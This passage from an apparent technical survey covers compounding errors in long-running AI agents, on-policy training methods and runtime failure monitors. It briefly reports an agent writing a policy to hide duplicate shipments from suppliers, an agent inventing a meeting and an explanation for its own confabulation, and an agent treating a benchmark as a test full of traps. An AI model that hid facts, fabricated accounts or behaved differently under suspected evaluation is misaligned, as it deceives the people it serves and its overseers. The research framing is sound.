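A few agents recovered. At message 245, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, and it did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It eventually reread an old email, which showed that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to restock. It then filled the machine and made some sales. The agent could have corrected its mistake earlier, but for most of the run it didn't look for the information it needed.

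Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents broke down when their context window filled up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled its window after 51 days and stopped selling after 102, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling after 8 days and filled its window on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between when the window filled and when sales stopped was only 0.167. Nine averages are too few to measure the relationship well, and they hide what happened in individual runs. Still, the early failures show that an agent can break down before its window is full. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window, though it should have done better if the problem were simply a lack of memory.

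### Current results

The successor benchmark, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads its leaderboard with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

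The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, over runs of 3,000 to 6,000 messages. This is good evidence that long runs don't inevitably lead to the breakdowns seen in 2025. But better models may not be the only cause of the improvement, because Andon Labs also clarified the scoring rules and added better tools for notes and reminders. The models' business decisions could still improve a lot. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

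An agent's final balance doesn't explain why it did badly. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on a benchmark in which AI agents run a vending machine for a year. The agent recognised the benchmark and recalled details from its paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have caused the small orders, but there isn't enough evidence in the log to be sure.

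In a logged run, Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments and wrote a policy in its notes of hiding them from suppliers. An agent willing to write such a policy might hide shipments without one, so researchers would have to delete the note and let the same run continue to find out whether the note caused later concealment.

### Two deployments

Real deployments are harder to interpret because nobody can run them again under the same conditions. In *Project Vend* (2025), which Anthropic conducted with Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. On 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't do this, it tried to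 email Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting, which never took place, in which security explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. After that, the agent returned to normal work.

The logs contain one made-up claim followed by others that fit it, and the agent's recovery also came with a made-up explanation. The sequence resembles self-delusion, in which an agent treats its own earlier statements as evidence. But Anthropic didn't know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. The early statements may have caused the later ones, or something else in the context may have prompted them all.

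In late 2026, Andon Labs let agents run real businesses of their own design. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* describes a business that made two sales of funeral programmes and lost $503. These losses aren't evidence of drift, because a new business may well lose money in its first three days even if its owner makes no mistakes.

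### The missing comparison

The failed vending runs don't show that misreading the delivery date caused the collapse, even though the misreading came first. A model that misreads one email may be prone to other mistakes, and its business might have failed a week later anyway. Comparing these runs with successful ones doesn't establish the cause either, because the successful agents may have been using a better plan from the start.

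With frozen states like those of Pakhomov and colleagues, matched runs could begin on the morning when the agent tried to restock too early. In half of the runs, the goods would still be on their way and the attempt would fail, as it did originally. In the other half, the goods would already be in storage, so the same instruction would work. Because only the consequence of the agent's action would differ, the difference in later failures would, after enough repetitions, measure the harm done by that one mistake. If the businesses failed equally often in both halves, the misreading would be a sign of a weak agent and not the cause of its collapse.

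Researchers could use the same method to test whether a repair helps in ReInBench, wherever they can restore the applications as well as the log. Anthropic can't do this for its office shop, because staff and customers would remember what the agent had told them.

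## Whether training on the agent's own states removes the problem

If an agent fails because its mistakes lead it into states its training data didn't cover, training it on those states should help more than training it on the same amount of ordinary expert data. Comparing the two can therefore test this explanation, as long as the data sets differ only in whose actions led to the states. On-policy data consists of examples from states that the agent being trained reached by its own actions.

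For a fair comparison, they have to keep several other things equal:

- The number of expert labels, because more data usually helps whatever states it covers.
- The expert and any hints it receives, because better labels help too.
- The tasks, and the rules for discarding failed runs.
- The starting model and the amount of training.

An extra control can show whether the training states need to be the learner's own. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) describes DART, a method that disturbs the expert's actions during recording so that the data include recoveries from states the learner did not cause. If these recordings helped as much as on-policy data, practicing recovery would matter more than matching the learner's own mistakes.

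A robotics study, *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), comes close to the ideal comparison. With 26,373 expert labels on states the expert had reached, the robot retrieved the object in 66.7% of test scenes. With the same number of labels on states the student had reached, it succeeded in 87.8%, a gain of 21 percentage points. Increasing the expert data to 111,555 labels, more than four times as many, raised success by only 12 points, to 78.8%. Robots make small continuous errors that text agents don't, so a language agent could gain much less from training on its own states.

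### Letting an expert take over

Lauffer and colleagues adapted DAgger to coding agents with a method called on-policy expert corrections:

1. The student model starts to work on a software bug.
2. At a random turn within the first 30, the expert model takes over. It sees the history in its own usual format, and nothing tells it that another model wrote the earlier steps.
3. The expert finishes the task in the repository as the student left it.
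4. The researchers keep the run only if the final code passes the tests. They also discard runs with long repetitive stretches, such as the same action three times in a row.
5. The student trains on the expert's actions. Its own turns stay in the input, but it doesn't learn to imitate them.

In one run, the student searched for a bug for 29 turns without success, and then the expert found and fixed it. Because the expert completes the run, tests can check the result, which isn't possible when an expert only labels single actions. The drawback is that only the expert's first action follows a history made entirely by the student.

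The larger student had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the expert. It solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Further training on 2,000 complete expert runs raised this to about 34.4%, while 961 corrections mixed with 961 complete runs raised it to 39.0%. With about 3,000 runs of each kind of data, the figures were 36.0% and 40.0%. For a 7-billion-parameter student with a weaker expert, the relative improvement over ordinary imitation was 14%.

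More labels can't explain the advantage, since each correction contains expert actions for only part of a run. Chance might explain some of it, because a success rate near 37% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. If the mismatch grows during a run, training on late takeovers should help more than training on early ones. With equal amounts of data, training on takeovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 gave success rates of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%. The rates rise in the expected order, but the lowest and highest differ by only eight problems.

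The labels mattered at least as much as the states. When the 32B student also learned to imitate its own turns in the corrected runs, it solved only 31.8%, so nearly all the benefit disappeared. Training it on its own complete runs made it considerably worse, even though all of those runs were successful.

### Mixing turns within a run

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) chose at random, at each turn of a run, whether the student or the teacher acted. Whichever acted, the teacher also provided the action it would take, and the student learned from that action. The teacher took every turn in the first round of data collection, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in the last three.

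The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The table shows how many of 466 SWE-bench Verified problems they solved.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
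| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Mixed turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Training on mixed turns scored 4.4 and 6.4 points higher than ordinary imitation, but the two methods used different amounts of data. Imitation used 684 teacher runs that had passed the tests. The mixed method collected 2,560 runs and kept every one that ended with a valid submission, whether or not the submission passed the tests. A fifth of the collected runs came from the teacher alone, so they were ordinary expert data.

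Li and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by giving each method the same number of training samples. On 100 of the problems, the 4B student reached 26% with mixed turns, while with imitation it peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%. This supports the idea that the states matter, although 100 problems is a small sample and imitation may have reused a smaller set of runs. On the student's own runs, the divergence between the student's and the teacher's action probabilities rose from 0.10 to 0.126 as imitation training continued, but stayed near 0.10 with mixed turns.

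Even so, the student seldom builds on its own mistakes in the mixed runs. When the teacher takes 60% of turns, the chance that the student takes any given three turns in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4%. The teacher usually acts right after a student's mistake. This may be why the method works better than on-policy distillation, where a weak student acts alone and can ruin a run early. But it also means the gain doesn't measure how useful it is to train on long stretches of self-induced shift.

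### The same tasks and the same number of examples

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) reports the best-controlled comparison for language agents. The teacher and student started as the same model, but the teacher received written advice on how to solve each kind of task. The student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities without seeing the advice. Each training example consisted of a history and one action, and the researchers varied which model wrote the history and which wrote the action. Every version used the same tasks and the same number of examples.

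Training is fully on-policy when the student writes both. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that training on the teacher's probabilities for text the student has begun corresponds to DAgger's learning step, except that the teacher provides a full distribution instead of a single expert action. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B on questions that require tools (ToolQA), office tasks (OfficeBench), household tasks (ALFWorld) and shopping (WebShop).

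| History from | Action begun by | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 17.2% | 7.0% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Teacher | Teacher | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Student | Teacher | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Teacher | Student | 79.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Student | Student | 74.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 58.9% |

Training on the teacher's histories and actions raised success by about 57 points, averaged over three models and all four benchmarks. Replacing the teacher's histories with the student's added another 2 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the student learned about the task from the teacher's labels, and only a little from covering the student's states. The proportions would differ for a student that already knew the task well. Greater variety may also account for part of the 2 points, because the student's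 histories were newly collected in every round, while the teacher's came from three stored runs per task.

Fully on-policy training did worst in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. When the student has already written half of an action, the teacher may have no good way to finish it. In histories with an uncorrected error, reviewers judged 80.2% of the Qwen3-8B teacher's own actions appropriate, but only 56.2% of its actions when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command.

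The benefit of the student's histories was clearer when Gao and colleagues tested how well the trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen students recovered from errors. They restarted the students from histories in which the untrained model had made a mistake. The student trained on its own histories, with the teacher supplying the actions, corrected the most errors and completed the most tasks. Training on teacher histories worked much better than fully on-policy training when tasks started normally, but only about as well from these faulty histories. This fits the training data, in which 83–85% of the student histories contained an uncorrected error, compared with 14–19% of the teacher's.

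Ordinary expert data was still useful, however. For the 14B model, training on an equal mixture of all four kinds of example beat training only on student histories with teacher actions by 0.5 to 3.3 points. The mixture worked better still when most of the teacher-only examples came early in training and most of the fully on-policy ones came late.

### How long the expert should continue

One expert action may not be enough to teach an agent how to recover. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) let a teacher continue from random points in a student's runs for one step, a few steps or until the end. It compared the results with those from imitating additional complete teacher runs, and counted the cost of everything the teacher wrote, including what the researchers later discarded.

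The largest gain came on 70 command-line tasks. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on continuations of up to three steps scored 5.4 points higher than the best imitation model (95% interval 0.4 to 10.4), at 83% lower teacher cost. The student trained on 1,520 examples, while the imitation models trained on up to 15,209 complete runs. With single-step continuations, the student scored about the same as it had before seeing any on-policy data, so training on its own states was evidently not enough here. The longer continuations show how a recovery proceeds, but they also contain up to three times as many expert actions, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

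The advantage over the best imitation model was only 0.5 points on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and 1.1 points on ALFWorld, where the interval included zero. HotpotQA runs last at most five turns, which leaves little time for drift. But ALFWorld runs can last 50 turns, so run length alone doesn't determine the benefit.

Discarding the teacher's failed continuations made no clear difference on either benchmark. This makes it less likely that Lauffer and colleagues' gain came mainly from their success filter, although their coding tasks were much longer.

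### A robot that still hesitates

On-policy data can't provide information that the agent can't observe. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) came across this limit in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* while testing whether action chunking, where a robot carries out several actions before observing again, helps mainly by limiting compounding error. If it did, training on the robot's own states should make frequent decisions work better and so reduce the best number of actions between observations.

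In a simulated task, a robot had to screw a leg onto a table. Its policy used the two latest camera frames to predict 15 actions, and the robot carried out between one and 15 of them before the policy predicted again. The researchers first trained the policy on 200 demonstrations. A person then marked the moment in each failed run when the robot needed help, and the researchers reset the simulation to that moment and recorded an expert's correction from there. Three rounds of this added 120 corrections.

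The best number of actions to take before looking again hardly changed. It changed much more when the researchers replaced the expert with one whose choices depended only on what the robot could see, and looking again after every action then worked best. The original expert sometimes paused or realigned the leg a set number of times, but the robot saw only two frames, which don't show how long a pause has lasted. The expert's corrections depended on the same counts, which the robot couldn't see, so it learned to avoid missed insertions but still got stuck repeating the alignment. In a version trained on human demonstrations, giving the policy 16 or 20 frames lowered the best number to one or two.

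Zeng and colleagues didn't rule out compounding error. With only 100 demonstrations, even the robot that learned from the fully observable expert did best with four actions at a time. In their one simulated task, missing information mattered more than compounding error once the data covered enough states. A coding agent could also lack information it needs when a programmer corrects its database address from memory.

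### Reinforcement learning and failed beginnings

Reinforcement learning trains on the agent's own states without an expert, but the agent usually learns only whether the whole run succeeded. In Li and colleagues' table, reinforcement learning barely improved the students, though it used only 293 training tasks. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* provides a fairer comparison on HotpotQA. Two versions of reinforcement learning needed about 1.7 and 2.1 hours on an eight-GPU machine to match the accuracy that single-step teacher continuations gave in the equivalent of 0.4 hours. Training on the agent's own states can therefore work without expert labels, but the learning is slower.

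Reinforcement learning also gives a model little practice at recovery once it usually succeeds. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and favours the attempts that score above the group's average. At a 95% success rate, 44% of groups of 16 attempts contain no failure, and the model learns nothing from them because all the scores are equal.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, made failures more common during training by starting the model partway through its own wrong attempts. They used 2,147 mathematics questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each question, they cut off a wrong attempt at a point from which the model still succeeded about half the time, and began reinforcement learning there. The table shows the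 average score on five mathematics tests. Its last two columns show how accuracy on 131 other questions changed when the model had to continue from the first 30% of one of its own attempts.

| Training | Average score | After a wrong start | After a right start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | −12.0 points | +20.0 points |
| Same questions, from the beginning | 40.7% | −13.1 points | +16.5 points |
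| New questions of medium difficulty | 44.0% | −16.9 points | +19.1 points |
| Same questions, from failed beginnings | 44.5% | −6.5 points | +12.1 points |

Training on new questions improved the average score almost as much as training on failed beginnings did, so most of that gain probably came from practising at a useful level of difficulty. Only training on the model's failures improved recovery, but it also led the model to make less use of a correct start. The small models that Nam and colleagues trained on artificial errors did not reliably get better at correcting their own answers, so using the model's real mistakes may be important. However, the experiment with failed beginnings involved only mathematical text, with no files or databases to repair.

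The states that are useful for training also change as the model learns. Kim and colleagues found that after 600 training steps, further practice on the same failed beginnings brought no improvement. When they collected new failures from the updated model, the average rose from 44.5% to 45.0%. The gain is small, but it suggests that a single collection of mistakes goes out of date.

### Two moving targets during training

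Training itself can cause a distribution shift that is easy to confuse with drift in a deployed agent. Reinforcement-learning software often generates a batch of text with one version of a model, μ, and uses it to train a newer version, π. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, show that the exact correction for this mismatch at token t is a product over all the tokens so far:

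Rₜ = [π(o₁ | s₁) / μ(o₁ | s₁)] · … · [π(oₜ | sₜ) / μ(oₜ | sₜ)]

where oᵢ is the token at position i and sᵢ is the text before it. If the new version gives every token in a text just 0.1% more probability, the product reaches 2.7 after 1,000 tokens. Cai and colleagues replaced this unstable product with its t-th root and tightened the limit on updates for later tokens. Their training remained stable where GRPO's eventually collapsed, and scores were up to 48% higher in relative terms on mathematics.

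This is a mismatch between two versions of a model. A deployed agent with fixed weights has only one version, so each of these ratios is 1, but its mistakes can still lead it into unfamiliar states. Stable training is therefore not evidence that an agent will recover from its errors.

Agents that learn to summarise their own history face a related difficulty. When training changes how the model writes summaries, it also changes the inputs for which the model must learn good actions. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) calls this feedback loop in training self-conditioning, a term also used for the tendency to repeat visible errors. Any agent's policy affects which observations it receives, so the paper goes too far in arguing that the loop violates a standard reinforcement learning assumption that observations don't depend on the policy. Summaries are unusual mainly because they can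 change nearly the whole input at once.

Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with separate learning signals for summaries and other actions. They also added a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty for differences between the model's action probabilities given the summary and those given the full history. Without the penalty, the agent's output became extremely repetitive after about 50 training steps, and training collapsed at step 173. With the penalty, training stayed stable, but each step took 934 seconds instead of 98.

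The penalty had a mixed effect on test scores, which measured overlap with the correct answer. It raised the score on HotpotQA from 34.9 to 38.5, but the score on PopQA, another question-answering test, fell slightly from 33.3 to 32.9. The penalty may also have steadied training simply by restricting how the model could change, so the collapse doesn't prove that shifting summaries were to blame. Training the agent with summaries from a separate, fixed model would test this, because the agent's updates could then no longer alter how its history is summarised.

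## How well detectors find failing runs

Even a well-trained agent has some runs that go wrong. A monitor that detected them early could stop the agent or ask a person for help before the damage spread. A monitor can try to detect any of three things: unfamiliar input, an error the agent has already made, or a task that will eventually fail.

The coding agent's run shows why the targets differ. Its parser error is unfamiliar input, but one edit would fix it. Its guessed database address is an error, but the agent may still correct it, as agents did with about half of the errors in ReInBench. If the address belongs to an old copy of the database, every later input may look ordinary even though the task has failed.

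### Unfamiliar runs that succeed

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated robot arm that had to put a block in a target area. In some runs, they changed the block's size and moved the target. The table gives approximate numbers of runs, calculated from the success rates.

| Conditions | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
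| Familiar | 120 | 80 |
| Changed | 216 | 384 |

Even a perfect detector of changed conditions would be poor at predicting failure. It would flag all 600 runs in the second row and none in the first, which would catch 83% of the failures but also raise a false alarm in 64% of the successful runs.

"Familiar" describes only the conditions the researchers set up. A robot that knocks over a block may create a scene that was not in its training data, so some of the 80 failures in familiar conditions may involve unfamiliar images caused by the robot's own actions.

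### FIPER's two scores

Römer and colleagues' system, FIPER, tries to predict failure by combining a novelty score with a measure of the robot's uncertainty. It works with policies that use action chunking and carry out the first few actions of each plan before planning again.

The novelty score uses a method called random network distillation, which needs two neural networks. The first, g, has random weights that never change. The second, f, learns to reproduce g's outputs on observations from successful runs. Because f has practised only on those observations, it usually copies g badly on anything very different. The score for an observation O is the distance between the two outputs:

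s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

Both networks receive the activations that the policy computes from the camera images instead of the images themselves, so the monitor tends to ignore visual details that don't matter to the policy.

A robot can often cope with a brief unfamiliar moment. FIPER therefore adds up the scores from the last w decisions:

η(t) = s(Oₜ) + s(Oₜ₋ₕ) + s(Oₜ₋₂ₕ) + …

where h is the number of actions between decisions. When Römer and colleagues used only the latest observation, the detector flagged most of the successful runs.

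To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 plans from the policy for the same observation and calculates the entropy of their actions. Entropy is low when the samples form a few tight groups. Variance can be large even when every plan is sensible, for example if half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. For each future step, FIPER sorts the sampled actions into bins and calculates the entropy from the share in each bin. If 32 samples fall evenly into two bins, the entropy is 1 bit, compared with 4 bits for 16 bins. FIPER adds up the entropy over all steps of the plan to get the action-chunk entropy, which it also sums over recent decisions.

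FIPER raises an alarm only if both totals are above their thresholds at the same time.

### Setting a threshold with successful runs

Researchers often can't collect examples of failure safely, so FIPER sets its thresholds using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each task on a real robot. One of its methods starts by recording the highest score in each of these M runs. If δ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, the threshold is the k-th smallest of those M values, where

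k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and δ = 0.1, k is 46. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 10% chance of setting off an alarm at any point from start to finish. The method is a form of conformal prediction, which turns past scores into limits with a guaranteed error rate.

This solves the problem of false alarms accumulating over many steps. Each run counts as one example, so the runs must be independent, but the steps within a run needn't be. The number of runs limits how strict the guarantee can be. With 10 runs, δ can't be lower than 1/11, or about 9%, because a lower δ would make k equal 11 and there are only 10 values.

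The guarantee limits false alarms only in conditions like those of the calibration runs, and it doesn't limit missed failures. FIPER's best results also come from a threshold that the guarantee doesn't cover. FIPER calculates this threshold separately for each moment in the run, which makes it more sensitive but lets false alarms accumulate again.

### What the combination adds

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two with real robots, which folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair under a table. The failures came from the policies themselves, though the researchers provoked many of them by changing the objects or their starting positions. The table gives averages over the five tasks. Its last column shows the average share of the time limit that had passed when the detector correctly flagged a failing run.

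| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty alone | 89% | 55% | 18% |
| Action uncertainty alone | 92% | 44% | 25% |
| Both, most sensitive threshold | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Both, guaranteed threshold that varies over time | 72% | 16% | 47% |

Requiring both signals removed many false alarms without missing more failures, but the alarms came later. The guaranteed threshold removed more false alarms but missed over a quarter of the failures. Its false alarm rate of 16% was still well above the 1% to 10% that Römer and colleagues had aimed for, mainly because the tests included changed conditions. They also trained the novelty network and set the thresholds on the same successful runs, which strictly speaking breaks the guarantee.

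A novelty score alone can raise an alarm before the robot has done anything wrong. In PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped object into position, the score flagged 80% of the failures after an average of 2% of the time limit, but it also flagged 69% of the successes. Alarms this early must be caused by how the scene looked at the start, so they are poor predictors of how the run will end.

But the novelty score seems to respond to more than changed conditions. In the simulated tasks, it was higher on average in runs that failed under familiar conditions than in runs that succeeded under changed ones. Nobody had altered the environment in those failed runs, so the robot's own actions probably caused much of the unfamiliarity.

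An alarm's usefulness depends on how often the policy fails. If the policy fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, then at the rates in the third row of the table, FIPER would flag 92 failures and 315 successes, so 23% of its alarms would be correct. With the guaranteed threshold, 33% would be correct. These percentages may be too low for a robot in familiar conditions, where false alarms should be rarer.

The study may also overstate how well FIPER would work in practice. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that gave the best results on the test tasks, though they did the same for the competing methods. The two real tasks had only 20 test runs each, yet each counts as much in the average as a simulated task with hundreds. FIPER was much weaker on some tasks than on others. When the robot sorted blocks into boxes, FIPER detected 75% of the failures and gave false alarms in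 43% of the successful runs.

### Thresholds in a new setting

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which came before FIPER, compared nine scores for detecting robot failures. Its system, FAIL-Detect, combines a score with a guaranteed threshold that changes over the run. The paper's new score uses a network trained to convert observations from successful demonstrations into noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. The network tends to convert unfamiliar observations into points far from the centre of that distribution, and the score is the squared distance from the centre.

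The robots in this study failed on their own in many ways. One policy, which had to put a square nut on a peg, sometimes dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted on the peg, or never picked it up. The new score often jumped at a visible mistake, such as when the nut slipped from the gripper or when two robot arms dropped the hammer they were passing between them. Such alarms come after the error, but they may still be early enough to prevent further damage.

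Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing would give 50%. Picking the best detection score for each test gave 76% on average in simulation and 74% on real robots. A user who had to choose one score in advance would probably do worse.

The thresholds came from successful runs in familiar conditions. They still worked well in simulation after the researchers raised the camera by 10 centimetres mid-run. On real robots, most of the scores did worse when the researchers crumpled a towel and put a blue spatula next to it, or replaced a white towel with a green one. Some scores flagged almost every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky and should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable for a robot that works near people, but it changes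 what is being detected from task failure to poor performance.

Setting the threshold with successful runs from the new conditions reduced the problem. But a robot has no such runs when it first encounters a green towel, which is when a monitor is most needed.

### Checks of consistency and progress

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor that checks whether a robot's successive plans agree and whether the robot is making progress. It doesn't use a novelty score.

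Suppose a robot plans 16 actions, carries out eight and then plans again. The last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. Sentinel samples many plans at each decision, measures the statistical distance between the overlapping parts and adds up these distances over the run. A robot whose plans keep switching between different ways around an obstacle will build up a high total. The threshold again comes from successful runs.

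A robot can also fail while its planned actions stay consistent, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. To catch this, Sentinel uses a vision-language model (GPT-4o in most of the tests) to assess whether the robot is still on track to complete the task. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so this check suits only failures that develop slowly. Sentinel raises an alarm if either check does.

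In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box. The table shows the results for boxes that differed in size and shape from those in training. The policy closed these boxes in 41% of runs.

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, using the policy's own encoding | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| Novelty, using a general image model (CLIP) | 100% | 100% | 8.2 s |
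| Consistency of plans | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Progress in the video | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| Sentinel (consistency and progress) | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |

Both novelty scores flagged every run with a changed box, so they didn't separate the successes from the failures. With familiar boxes, novelty in the policy's encoding detected only 25% of the failures. The consistency check detected all of them and raised false alarms in 6% of the successes. Agia and colleagues found, however, that novelty did well on PushT.

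The consistency check detected only 44% of failures in tests where, in most failures, the robot behaved consistently as it failed. Adding the video check raised detection to 93% and increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. In tests with a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel flagged all ten failures and one of ten successes.

A language agent that treats its own guess as evidence might fail in the same steady way. If every plan the coding agent writes assumes the firewall is at fault, measuring uncertainty or consistency would not reveal a problem, but checking progress might, because the service still can't reach its data.

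Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents the same Sentinel experiments and results. It also describes a separate method that traces a policy's successes and failures to the training demonstrations that influenced them. This method is used to diagnose runs after they end, so it doesn't improve Sentinel's detection rates.

### Could a clock do as well?

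Sentinel's consistency total can only grow. Failed runs usually last until the time limit, while successful ones end earlier, so a failed run may cross the threshold just because it is long. In FAIL-Detect's nut-and-peg task, the average run took 151 steps, but the consistency check raised its alarms at step 352 on average. Flagging any run that lasted much longer than usual might have worked just as well.

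Xu and colleagues then compared the consistency total with a threshold suited to each point in the run. The average alarm moved forward to step 119, and accuracy weighted by the mix of successes and failures rose from 38% to 76%. Plan consistency therefore carries information beyond the length of the run, at least in this task. But when the robot had to move a can under familiar conditions, the same change lowered accuracy from 31% to 22%.

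Römer and colleagues also found that detectors that add up scores over the whole run identify failures mainly by the run's length. Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of over 90% for the consistency check on PushT. Römer and colleagues used the same recorded runs but added up only recent scores, and got 71%. They also calibrated the thresholds differently, so run length may not explain the whole gap.

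FIPER's shorter window only partly avoids the issue. Its best settings used windows of 25 and 50 decisions, but runs in the chair task had at most 22, so the "recent" scores in that task covered the entire run. Comparing each total with the totals of successful runs at the same point helps, but a detector that uses only elapsed time would still be a useful baseline.

### Nine inserted faults

Robot studies that label runs only as successes or failures can't show exactly when the input became unfamiliar. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) inserted a fault at step 166 of each 500-step run, so they knew the exact moment. Their agent had to land a small simulated spacecraft using three engines. They trained eight detectors on 30 ordinary flights and tested them on 20 flights with each fault.

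The researchers inserted five of the nine faults into recordings of finished flights and the other four while the agent was flying. The main measure is AUROC, here the probability that a score from a faulty flight is higher than one from the same period of an ordinary flight. A value of 0.5 means that the detector does no better than chance. The table lists the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The false-alarm column gives the share of ordinary steps that this detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps.

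| Inserted fault | Inserted into | AUROC | False alarms | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensors | Recording | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings set to zero | Recording | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Sensor readings shuffled over time | Recording | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Recording | 0.997 | 1% | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | Recording | 0.697 | 85% | 322.8 |
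| Engine control stuck on one action | Live flight | 0.919 | 51% | 45.3 |
| All movements scaled up | Live flight | 0.927 | 17% | 297.3 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | Live flight | 0.636 | 88% | 334.0 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | Live flight | 0.869 | 49% | 326.1 |

All nine faults are external novelty, because none comes from the agent's own errors. The stuck control comes closest to self-induced shift, because the spacecraft keeps repeating a wrong action and drifts into unusual positions. But the agent didn't choose that action and may well have been sending the right commands. In the five edited recordings, the agent never saw the faulty readings, so it couldn't react to them.

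The four easiest faults to detect were among those five. They produce readings that hardly ever occur in ordinary flight, or combinations that make no physical sense. An agent's own mistake, by contrast, usually leads to a state that is physically possible and, at first, only slightly unusual. Small changes were much harder to detect than large ones. The best detector's AUROC was 0.61 when Mittag and colleagues scaled movements up by 15%, and 0.93 when they more than doubled them.

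The benchmark also shows that a detector can rank steps well and still raise an alarm late. The detector that was best at recognising scaled movements predicts the next state from the current state and action, and gives a high score when the prediction is wrong. Its threshold was the highest score it had given to any held-out step of ordinary flight. Because that threshold was so high, the detector took an average of 297 steps to raise an alarm, where 334 would mean that it never did. A simpler detector, based on statistics such as averages and trends over recent steps, ranked the steps almost as well (0.90) and raised its first alarm after 27 steps.

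Six of the eight detectors also tended to score the later part of a flight higher even when nothing was wrong. For one of them, scores from after step 166 of an ordinary flight were higher than earlier scores 81% of the time. When the comparison was with ordinary flights at the same time steps, this detector was hardly better than guessing (0.54). A rising novelty score is therefore evidence of drift only if it rises faster than in successful runs at the same stage. This also applies to language agents, because their histories always get longer during a run.

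Mittag and colleagues measured how well detectors recognised the fault, whether or not the spacecraft later crashed. Their results therefore show how well detectors recognise unfamiliar input, and can't be compared directly with the rates at which FIPER and Sentinel detected failed tasks.

### Detecting errors in language agents

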